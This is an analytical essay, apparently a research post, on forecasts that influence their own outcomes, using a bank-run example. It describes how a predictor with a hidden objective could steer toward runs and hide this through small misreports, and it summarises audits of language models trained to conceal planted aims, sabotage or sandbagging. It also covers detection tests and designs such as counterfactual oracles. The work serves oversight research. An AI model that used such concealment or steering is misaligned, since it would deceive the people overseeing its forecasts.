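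Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. With 100 banks per group and run rates near one half, the region includes every difference below about 14 percentage points. They also tried the test on records from an online fashion shop that had placed some items on the page at random, treating an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000.

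A null result can also be misleading when the effect is large. Suppose a high forecast frightens depositors at small banks but prompts regulators to rescue large ones. The two effects could cancel, leaving the overall run rate the same with and without published forecasts. Withholding forecasts can also distort the comparison, since depositors may take silence as bad news, and a run at a bank in the newspaper may frighten customers of a bank that the editor left out.

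If depositors respond only to the printed number, the results of one experiment can apply to several versions of the predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe models of this kind, in which any two predictors that make the same predictions have the same effects. Estimating those effects from ordinary deployment records is harder. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that recording the forecasts is not generally enough to identify what they caused, although it can be if, for example, the forecasts took only a few distinct values.

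### Asking about forecasts that nobody printed

Once the editor knows that announcements matter, the editor can then ask the predictor what would happen if the newspaper printed 0.1, 0.3 or nothing, and whether any other forecasts would come true. An honest predictor that understands the depositors would answer 10% for a forecast of 0.1, 24.6% for 0.3 and 20% for no forecast. It would also answer that 0.1 and 0.6 would come true if printed, just as 0.9 would.

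A predictor that steers towards runs has a reason to hide this, because an editor who knew about the calm forecast might print it. The crudest way to hide it is to predict falsely that a forecast of 0.1 would lead to runs at 40% of banks. The editor could expose that falsehood by printing 0.1 for about twenty banks.

A subtler lie would be much harder to catch. To make 0.9 look like the only stable point, the predictor has to report that, for every forecast below 0.9, runs would be slightly more common than forecast. This is already true below 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the predictor would have to exaggerate the run rate, but never by much more than 5.4 percentage points. For a forecast of 0.3, it could report a run rate just above 30% when the true rate is 24.6%. The editor would need to print 0.3 about 550 times to have a good chance of noticing.

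Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the cases that can still occur after the forecast, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about those that cannot. If the newspaper always prints 0.9, the predictor's claims about what would happen if it printed 0.1 can't be checked against an outcome, just as a forecast about a loan can't be checked if the central bank never makes the loan. Printing the other forecasts occasionally, at random, would give the predictor some reason to answer correctly and give the editor a way to check. Records of what happened when forecasts were withheld do the same for the question of what happens when the newspaper prints no forecast.

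An incomplete answer does not prove concealment, because an ordinary retrained predictor trained only on the results of printing 0.9 may have no information about the rest of the curve. Concealment and a lack of data should still produce different patterns across many questions, since a predictor that merely lacks data should not omit calm forecasts more often than alarming ones.

A complete answer doesn't show that the predictor's objective is benign either. The predictor could describe all three stable points correctly and still announce 0.9 because it favours runs. The editor would then know that the predictor had a choice, but not why it chose 0.9.

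### Looking for a lean across many questions

A preference is hard to detect from a single choice between two accurate forecasts, but it should become apparent over many. Suppose the editor suspects that the predictor favours bank runs. The editor finds ten banks that each have a calm and an alarming stable point with the same expected error, so the score cannot explain the predictor's choice between them. The predictor announces the alarming forecast all ten times.

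A predictor that steered towards runs 90% of the time would produce a run in all ten cases with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A neutral selection rule, which produces a run half the time, would do so with probability $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$. The likelihood ratio is about 357, enough to raise the probability that the predictor steers towards runs from 10% to 97.5%.

However, innocent rules can still favor one stable point. If the newspaper started its forecasts during a banking panic, ordinary retraining might lead to the alarming stable point 80% of the time. It would produce all ten alarming forecasts with probability 0.107, and the likelihood ratio would be only about 3. The same evidence would raise the probability of the aim from 10% to 27%.

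| Alarming forecasts out of ten | Likelihood ratio against a neutral rule | Likelihood ratio against a rule that leans 80% towards runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The steering predictor would average nine out of ten, but that score is very weak evidence against the leaning rule. A predictor that steered 90% of the time would need about 16 questions to reach a likelihood ratio of 357 against the neutral rule and about 160 to reach it against the leaning rule.

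The result depends heavily on how an innocent predictor would have behaved, so the editor should measure that instead of assuming a coin toss. An editor with an estimate of each bank's reaction function could simulate ordinary retraining from the same starting forecasts and see where it ends. The most useful questions are those on which retraining would probably end at the calm point. If it would reach the alarming point only 5% of the time, each alarming forecast has a likelihood ratio of 18, and two together have a ratio of 324.

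The calculation also assumes that the ten choices are independent. If one scare pushed all ten forecasts over their thresholds in the same week, they count as one piece of evidence, and the ratio is 1.8 instead of 357.

#### Suspicions that come from the data

Suppose the editor had no particular suspicion and went looking for patterns. The predictor might favour large banks, northern towns, family firms or the clients of some lender, among many other groups. If the editor checked 100 unrelated patterns, each in either direction, a neutral predictor would produce at least one lean of ten out of ten about 18% of the time.

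An editor who finds such a lean should therefore give it less weight than one who predicted it. Suppose the 10% probability of a hidden objective was spread evenly over 200 possible aims. Each aim began at 0.05%, and a likelihood ratio of 357 raises the one that fits the data to only about 15%. The editor can then write the suspicion down and test it on new questions. If ten new questions all showed the same lean, the probability would rise to over 98%.

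Missing real steering by looking for the wrong pattern is as much of a problem as finding a false pattern. A predictor whose objective was to ruin one lender's competitors could forecast a 0.9 probability of a run for each of them and 0.1 for every other bank. Every forecast would be accurate, and the total number of runs might look ordinary. To detect the objective, the editor would have to compare the competitors with similar banks elsewhere, and would first have to think of grouping the banks by their rivalry with that lender.

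#### Aims that rarely act

A hidden objective might also influence only a few forecasts. If a predictor steered towards runs on one question in a hundred and was neutral on the others, 50.4% of its forecasts would land on the alarming side instead of 50%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 120,000 questions. If the objective applied to one question in a thousand, a random sample would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one such question.

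The editor can do much better by choosing questions on which someone would have a strong reason to steer, such as forecasts for the largest banks or forecasts made just before a merger. This works only if the predictor would steer on the same questions that the editor considers important.

### Changing which outcome the aim would favour

Suppose the editor suspects the predictor of serving the newspaper's owner, who trades in bank shares. In a swap test, the editor asks the predictor for two forecasts about the same bank. In the first version the owner profits from a run, and in the second from the bank's survival. Depositors know nothing about the owner's trades, so a given forecast would affect them the same way in both versions. An honest predictor should therefore give the same forecast both times. A predictor that served the owner would announce 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the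 second.

The swap largely solves the problem of innocent leans. A rule that reaches the alarming forecast 80% of the time suits the owner with probability 0.8 when the owner wants a run, but only 0.2 when the owner wants the bank to survive. If the two results are independent, the rule suits the owner both times with probability 0.16, whereas a predictor that suits the owner 90% of the time does so in both cases with probability 0.81. After five pairs in which the forecast followed the owner's interest both ways, the likelihood ratio against the rule is about 3,300. Ten forecasts that all predicted runs gave a ratio of only about 3 against the same rule.

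The editor needs several pairs, because an honest predictor that picks among stable points at random will sometimes change its answer by chance. The owner's position must also carry no information about the bank. If owners usually bet against banks they know are weak, an honest predictor should raise its forecast when it learns of such a bet. Assigning the positions at random, and telling the predictor so, would rule out that explanation for a changed forecast.

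The test covers only the aim that the editor thought to swap. A predictor that favoured runs for their own sake would ignore the owner's trades and so pass. Rewording the question can help a little. If the editor asks for the probability that the bank survives, and depositors understand both wordings the same way, a predictor that favours runs would announce 0.1. One that merely tends to settle on high numbers would announce 0.9, which means no run.

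Researchers have run a successful swap test on language models, though it did not involve forecasts. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. They then tested one model using prompts written with full knowledge of the planted behaviour. The loyalty appeared in 18% of attempts with the right politician's name, compared with 4% to 8% with any of four other names. When an automated auditor knew the name but not the conditions, the loyalty hardly ever appeared, so the swap showed no meaningful difference. The test can therefore reveal an aim only in situations where that aim is active.

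### Searching a model for planted objectives

The tests so far use only the predictor's numerical outputs. If the predictor is a language model, auditors can also question it about its aims or examine its internal workings. Researchers test how well this works by planting an objective in a model and asking other people or models to discover it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of such models. It contains 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring one country's interests. The models were also trained not to admit the behaviour. A language model acting as an automated investigator questioned each one and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, in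 which a second model wrote varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped on some targets but did worse overall than the best questioning methods. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

People have done better than automated auditors in at least one case. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a planted objective. The AI developer Anthropic later gave the same game to automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single auditor succeeded 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the auditors, so the rates may be unrepresentative.

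How well these tests work depends heavily on knowing what to look for. When Anthropic's researchers named a behaviour and asked an automated system to build a test for it, 88% of the resulting tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. An open-ended search found seven of ten planted behaviours, but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read. For the narrow loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models, five fixed questioning techniques never succeeded until the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. The selection audit has the same problem, since it is easy to check for a particular lean but hard to guess which one to check for.

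Auditors can also wrongly flag harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform. The auditors at first flagged all three harmless models and classified only one of the five models correctly. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

Auditors did much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage their developer's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only one saboteur, because its summary of about 2,100 test conversations per model obscured the few incriminating ones. The saboteurs acted openly,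 and nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage or to notice tests.

More capable models may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. To get around this, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, propose questioning a weaker model trained to imitate the suspect model. They trained the imitator on suspect models' answers to everyday requests, hoping it would learn the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it.

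Across 14 planted behaviours from AuditBench, the imitators' peak confession rates under the most direct questioning averaged 65%, compared with 22% for the originals. An auditor who did not know the behaviour identified at least its topic from three answers in 78% of attempts with the imitators and 38% with the originals. Imitators of a harmless model made almost no false confessions for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The imitators' advantage was much smaller when they had a different base model from the original, or when the original had gone through a harsher kind of training against confession. The originals had only learned to deny their behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether the method works on a model that recognises audits.

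#### How far this carries over to forecasting

None of these studies planted an aim in a forecaster, where it would be harder to spot. A sabotaged computer program or an invented citation is suspicious on its own, but a forecast of 0.9 followed by runs at nine banks in ten is not. An auditor could read every answer the predictor gave without finding a false one, so to detect steering, the auditor would have to compare its choices across many questions with several stable points.

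Confession may also be less useful. Prasanna and colleagues chose models that could describe their planted behaviour before anyone trained them to hide it, because a model cannot confess to something it doesn't know. A predictor might favour alarming forecasts because of a belief that its own record keeps confirming, as in the example from the Predict-O-Matic debate, and it would then have nothing to confess. Auditors cannot interview a system that outputs only probabilities, although they could still examine its internals.

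Sheshadri and colleagues warn that an objective planted through brief, narrow training may also leave clearer traces in a model than one that emerged gradually, which would make it easier to find. Their success rates come only from models with planted objectives, so they don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

Even if the audit never raised a false alarm, a clean result would be modest evidence of a benign objective. If an audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, finding nothing in this predictor lowers the probability that it has one from 10% to 4.5%. At the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest models, the probability falls only to 8%. That is still somewhat lower than the 9.5% that remained after an accurate record in the earlier illustration, provided that the detection rates carry over to this predictor.

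A more relevant experiment would train some predictors to prefer one kind of outcome and others only to fit the data. Auditors who didn't know which was which would give both kinds the same questions, each with several stable points, and see whether selection and swap tests could tell them apart. The experimenters would first have to check that the predictors trained to have a preference could find the stable points they were supposed to prefer, since a predictor might fail to steer only because it lacked the ability. Krueger and colleagues kept their tasks small for the same reason.

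## Designs that take the choice away from the predictor

Since tests can miss a hidden objective, another approach is to prevent the predictor from choosing among stable points. A preference for bank runs would then do little harm, even if nobody found it.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*. The system answers a question, and a random device then hides a small share of the answers from everyone. When the device hides an answer, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. When people get to read the answer, the system scores zero whatever happens next. If $I$ is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

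$$R = I \times S(p, y)$$

A hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so a proper scoring rule again gives the best expected score to the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the newspaper withholds one forecast in a hundred, and runs hit 20% of banks when it prints nothing, so the best forecast is 0.2. The predictor gets no information about which forecasts the newspaper will withhold. A predictor whose objective was to cause runs would therefore have to forecast 0.9 every time, and it would miss by 70 percentage points whenever the newspaper printed nothing.

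The predictor's job here is to forecast the withheld cases, so a miss on them is an ordinary error, unlike in the previous section's test of influence. A smaller push is harder to detect. A predictor that announced 0.3 instead of 0.2 would raise the run rate from 15.8% to 24.6%, and an editor would need about 150 withheld forecasts, out of about 15,000 in all, to notice.

The guarantee covers a system that optimizes only for its reward and can't tamper with the automatic scoring. Even then, the design has practical drawbacks. The system learns only from withheld answers, so a question about a medical treatment is useful for training only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is withheld. And if the newspaper withholds one predictor's forecast, it can't print a second predictor's forecast instead, because the first predictor would then have to forecast the effects of the printed forecast.

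Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast was published, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when the forecast was withheld, but its error persisted when the forecast was published. For a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast led the company to earn 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

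Heitzig objects that once someone has read the answer, it no longer describes their situation. In his startup example, the founder would hear that her chance of success is 0.4, which is correct if nobody hears the prediction. Once her investors hear it too, her chance falls to 0.31.

This objection is strong when the reader wants to know what will happen, but some readers want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we hope to make the answer false by acting on it. A regulator deciding whether a bank needs help would want to know the chance of a run if nobody heard a forecast. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are withheld only inside the system's planning model, so real users always get theirs. The drawback is that real records no longer show what happens when users get no answer.

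Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only pick from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits how much a dangerous system could communicate, but it doesn't solve the bank-run problem, because a list of only 0.1 and 0.9 would still let the predictor decide whether most of the banks survive.

### Forecasting each response separately

In the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, every plain forecast is wrong, but a pair of conditional forecasts, one for each social distancing policy, can be correct.

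This works only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the policy, and nothing else affects both the policy and the outcome. If an alarming forecast also led people to stay at home voluntarily, the number of cases without a distancing policy would still depend on the forecast, and the forecaster would have to condition on people's behaviour as well. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the responses it conditions on block every path between the forecast and the outcome.

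For a bank run this requirement is awkward. The newspaper could forecast the chance of a run with and without a loan from the central bank, but depositors read the newspaper too. To block their reaction, it would have to condition on how many of them withdraw their money, which is almost the same thing as the run. "If most depositors withdraw, there will be a run" is correct and useless. Conditional forecasts suit a decision by one identifiable body better than the reaction of a crowd. (When conditioning is impractical, a short horizon can help. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid in Germany and Poland that forecast only a short way ahead, so that new policies had little time to matter.)

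Even if the depositors don't react, the newspaper could scare the central bank out of lending with a false forecast that nobody tests. Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 and proved that if one forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that this person will choose the best option.

Besides favoring predictable outcomes, a predictor may steer a decision toward the option whose forecast it can correct. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses a market to choose between solar and wind energy. The market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. Before the last expert reports, the forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but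 believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast, and never tests the false claim about wind.

### Changing the score

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. Suppose the central bank values a surviving bank at 1 and a failed one at 0. The chance of a run is 0.3 with the loan and 0.95 without it, so lending raises the expected value by 0.65. The accuracy bonus must be smaller than this difference. With a maximum bonus of 0.5, reduced in proportion to the Brier loss, an honest newspaper expects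 a total payment of about 1.10. One that scares the central bank out of lending expects about 0.53, although its forecast is more accurate.

This gives the forecaster an aim about outcomes, but one that its designers wrote down. The designers have to know what they want and the smallest difference in value between any two options. The newspaper's forecast for the option not taken can also be wrong, as long as it leads to the same decision. Chen and colleagues show that someone who wants only the right decision can instead ask an expert to recommend an action. This works for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who maximises an expected value.

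The other remedy is to score only the forecast's error and leave out the uncertainty of the event. If the newspaper gives the same forecast $p$ for $n$ comparable banks and a share $\hat p$ of them suffer runs, its penalty is

$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the observed share, so the penalty averages $(p-f(p))^2$. It no longer includes the term $f(p)(1-f(p))$, which rewarded the newspaper for making runs more predictable. A forecast of 1 now has an expected penalty of 0.003 and a forecast of 0.9 has none, so the score no longer favours 1. This method also works for plain forecasts, as long as a correct one exists, but it needs at least two cases for each response that occurs.

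This remedy makes a hidden objective harder for an editor to detect, because all three stable points now have an expected penalty of exactly zero. Under the Brier score, a predictor that preferred 0.6 would have had a conspicuously high loss of 0.24, whereas here it could choose 0.6 with no expected penalty. The score no longer favours any outcome, but the predictor still chooses among the stable points.

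A third approach randomizes the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that a score can strictly reward honesty about every option only if the decision maker takes each option with a probability above zero. The score for the chosen option is then divided by the probability of choosing it, so rare choices count for more. If the central bank follows the better-looking forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time, an honest newspaper has an expected loss of $0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.26$, whichever option the central bank favours. The false forecast of a 99% chance of a run with the loan would raise the expected loss to 0.73.

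The drawback is that the central bank must refuse one useful loan in twenty, which causes about three extra runs per hundred banks. If it refused less often, the rare scores would be larger and the average noisier. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random decisions by scoring experts on an observable proxy for each option's consequences. The decision then doesn't affect the score, but the forecasts are only as useful as the proxy.

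### Making predictors compete

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gets around the result of Othman and Sandholm by using two or more predictors. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. With two predictors and the Brier score, predictor A's expected score is

$$(p_B - q)^2 - (p_A - q)^2$$

where $q$ is the true probability for the option taken. The uncertainty term $q(1-q)$ has cancelled out. A more predictable outcome helps both predictors equally, so neither gains by bringing it about.

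The decision maker also needs a suitable rule for combining the forecasts. It can believe the most favourable forecast for each option and take the option that looks best. Suppose both predictors falsely forecast a 99% chance of a run if the central bank makes the loan. The central bank refuses, and both score zero. If A switches to the true figure of 30%, the central bank believes A and lends, A gains 0.476 and B loses the same amount, so the shared lie is unstable. Overstating an option's prospects doesn't help a predictor either, because the central bank would take that option and an honest rival would score better on it.

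Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and all predictors forecast its outcome correctly. Any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and has this guarantee must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get the incentive by accident. The options also have to be specific. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence the choice of dish. Forecasting a disappointing meal might lead the professor to order something cheap and predictable. Describing every option in detail makes the list very long, but the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of its length.

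The experiments used a simulated decision with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately let training account for the effect of each forecast on the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving with competition. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster and more thoroughly than training that ignored the forecast's effect.

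The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information and care only about their scores. Two copies of a predictor that favoured bank runs could both issue the false forecast of 99%. The central bank would then refuse the loan, and each copy would score zero, as two honest predictors would. Competition therefore removes a reward for manipulation but doesn't protect against an aim the competitors share.

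### Answering with a set

Heitzig's design still predicts what will happen once readers have seen the prediction, which is the question they actually ask. When several numbers would be correct, the system reports a set of them instead of choosing one.

Requiring only that the probability after the announcement lie somewhere in the announced set is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always qualifies, and in the startup example so do the sets containing only 0.1 and only 0.9. Neither of those two sets contains the other, so someone would still have to choose between them.

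The stronger requirement takes into account that readers may narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "0.1 to 0.4" might settle on 0.2 and act on that. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the system announces the set $C$. The set must satisfy

$$C = \{\,f(C') : C' \subseteq C\,\}$$

The set $C$ contains exactly the probabilities that can result when a reader takes some narrower set $C'$ from the answer. Enlarging a set can only add possible reactions, so a smallest solution exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. If the announcement has no effect, the smallest solution is the ordinary probability.

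In the startup example the stable points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chance of success without any forecast is 0.4. Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint $m$ of the announced range and that a wide range unsettles her, which pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. If $w$ is the width of the range and $g$ is the reaction to a single number, then

$$f(C) = (1-0.6w)\,g(m) + 0.6w \times 0.4$$

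To find the smallest set, we start with no answer at all and keep adding the reactions:

1. No answer leads to 0.4, so 0.4 is in the set.
2. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, so 0.31 is in the set too.
3. Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing "0.31 or 0.4" leads to 0.27.

The numbers continue down towards 0.1. The finished set contains everything from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.4. It doesn't contain 0.8 or 0.9, because a process that starts at 0.4 never gets past the threshold at 0.8. If we allow only unbroken ranges, the answer is 0.1 to 0.4.

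The even-handed variant starts with a set that contains the no-forecast baseline and all three stable points. The smallest set that includes them and meets the requirement is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Announcing that range would lead to a 41% chance of success.

Heitzig also proves a simple rule for unbroken ranges. It applies if higher forecasts never lower the probability, and if the reaction to an announced range always falls within the reactions to the individual numbers in it. The smallest range then runs from the baseline to the stable point that retraining would reach from there. For the bank, the baseline is 0.2 and that stable point is 0.1, so the range is "0.1 to 0.2" and the predictor cannot select 0.9.

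However, nobody else can select a better outcome either. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 0.7, the same rule would publish "0.7 to 0.9", even though an announcement of 0.1 would have been correct and most of the banks would have survived. The even-handed answer would be "between 10% and 90%", which includes 0.1 but tells depositors very little. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so a person still has to choose one in advance.

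### Publishing the rule for choosing

Bengio and colleagues allow the choice but leave it to separate code, which uses the predictor's estimates of what each possible forecast would cause.

For this to work, the predictor must treat its published output as an *intervention*, meaning an action imposed from outside, rather than as evidence. The news that a newspaper had printed 0.9 might only show that the bank was already weak, whereas the code needs to know what printing 0.9 would cause. Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a self-consistent forecast $q$ as

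$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \text{do}(\text{print } q))$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. For the bank, the code would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It then has to choose by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. Acceptable ones include calibration on fixed data, how nearly a number satisfies the equation, and a lower predicted probability of some specified harm. If no number satisfies the equation exactly, the code can print the one that comes closest.

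The criteria are of little use here unless they refer to outcomes, because a rule based on accuracy alone would rank 0.1 and 0.9 equally. If the specified harm is a run, the code prints 0.1. This is steering, but the newspaper does it openly, and a critic can read the rule and dispute it.

The filter on risky answers, called the *guardrail*, withholds a forecast if printing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with printing nothing. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$.) Printing 0.9 raises the chance of a run from 20% to 90%, which increases the log-odds by about 3.6. Printing 0.6 increases them by about 1.8. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block both forecasts and allow 0.1.

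Heitzig suggests that the set-valued rule could serve as the published criterion. That would leave less to human judgement, but the criterion would no longer favour the calmer forecast.

### Who chooses now?

| Design | What determines the answer | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The chance of the event when nobody reads a forecast | Errors on withheld forecasts |
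| Conditional forecasts | The decision maker chooses a response | The decision, and the forecast for the response taken |
| Score for error alone | The predictor still chooses | Accuracy, which is the same at every stable point |
| Competing predictors | A decision rule applied to their forecasts | The rule, but not whether the predictors share an aim |
| Set-valued answer | A mathematical rule and the no-forecast baseline | The rule and the calculation |
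| Audited selection | Separate code with published criteria | The code and the criteria |

The counterfactual oracle leaves the least room for a hidden preference, because it replaces the original question with one that has a single right answer, which the withheld cases test directly. The set-valued answer and audited selection keep the original question and make the selection rule public, which improves on a predictor that picks 0.9 for reasons nobody can see. A newspaper that can say in advance which harms it wants to avoid has good reason to prefer audited selection, because only that design would reliably select 0.1 for this bank, regardless of the baseline.

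Both designs, however, apply a public rule to private estimates. The code can't find the stable point at 0.1 unless the predictor reports what would happen if the newspaper printed 0.1. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since only the announced answer can be checked against an outcome. The problem is especially severe for sets. There are 5,151 possible ranges with endpoints in whole percentage points, and a newspaper that always prints the same range observes the reaction to only that range. The rule for unbroken ranges helps because it requires only the reactions to single numbers between the baseline and the stable point.

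Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial settings in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This could teach a predictor how people react to forecasts in general, but not how this town's depositors would react, so the newspaper would still have to print other forecasts occasionally.

A predictor with a hidden objective could also misreport these reactions. As the previous section showed, exaggerating the run rate by little more than five points would make 0.9 look like the only stable point. Code that followed its published criteria perfectly would then select 0.9. Under the set-valued rule, the false reactions would lead upwards from the baseline, so the newspaper would wrongly publish "0.2 to 0.9" instead of "0.1 to 0.2".

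The guardrail makes this deception harder. Even if the code found only 0.9, it would compare a 90% chance of a run with the 20% chance if the newspaper printed nothing. It would then withhold the forecast. To get 0.9 printed, the predictor would also have to overstate the chance of a run without a forecast by about 50 points or more, and a few withheld forecasts would expose a lie that large. Hiding only the calm forecast would still do some damage, because the guardrail would block the alarming one and the newspaper would print nothing. Twenty banks in a hundred would then suffer runs instead of ten.
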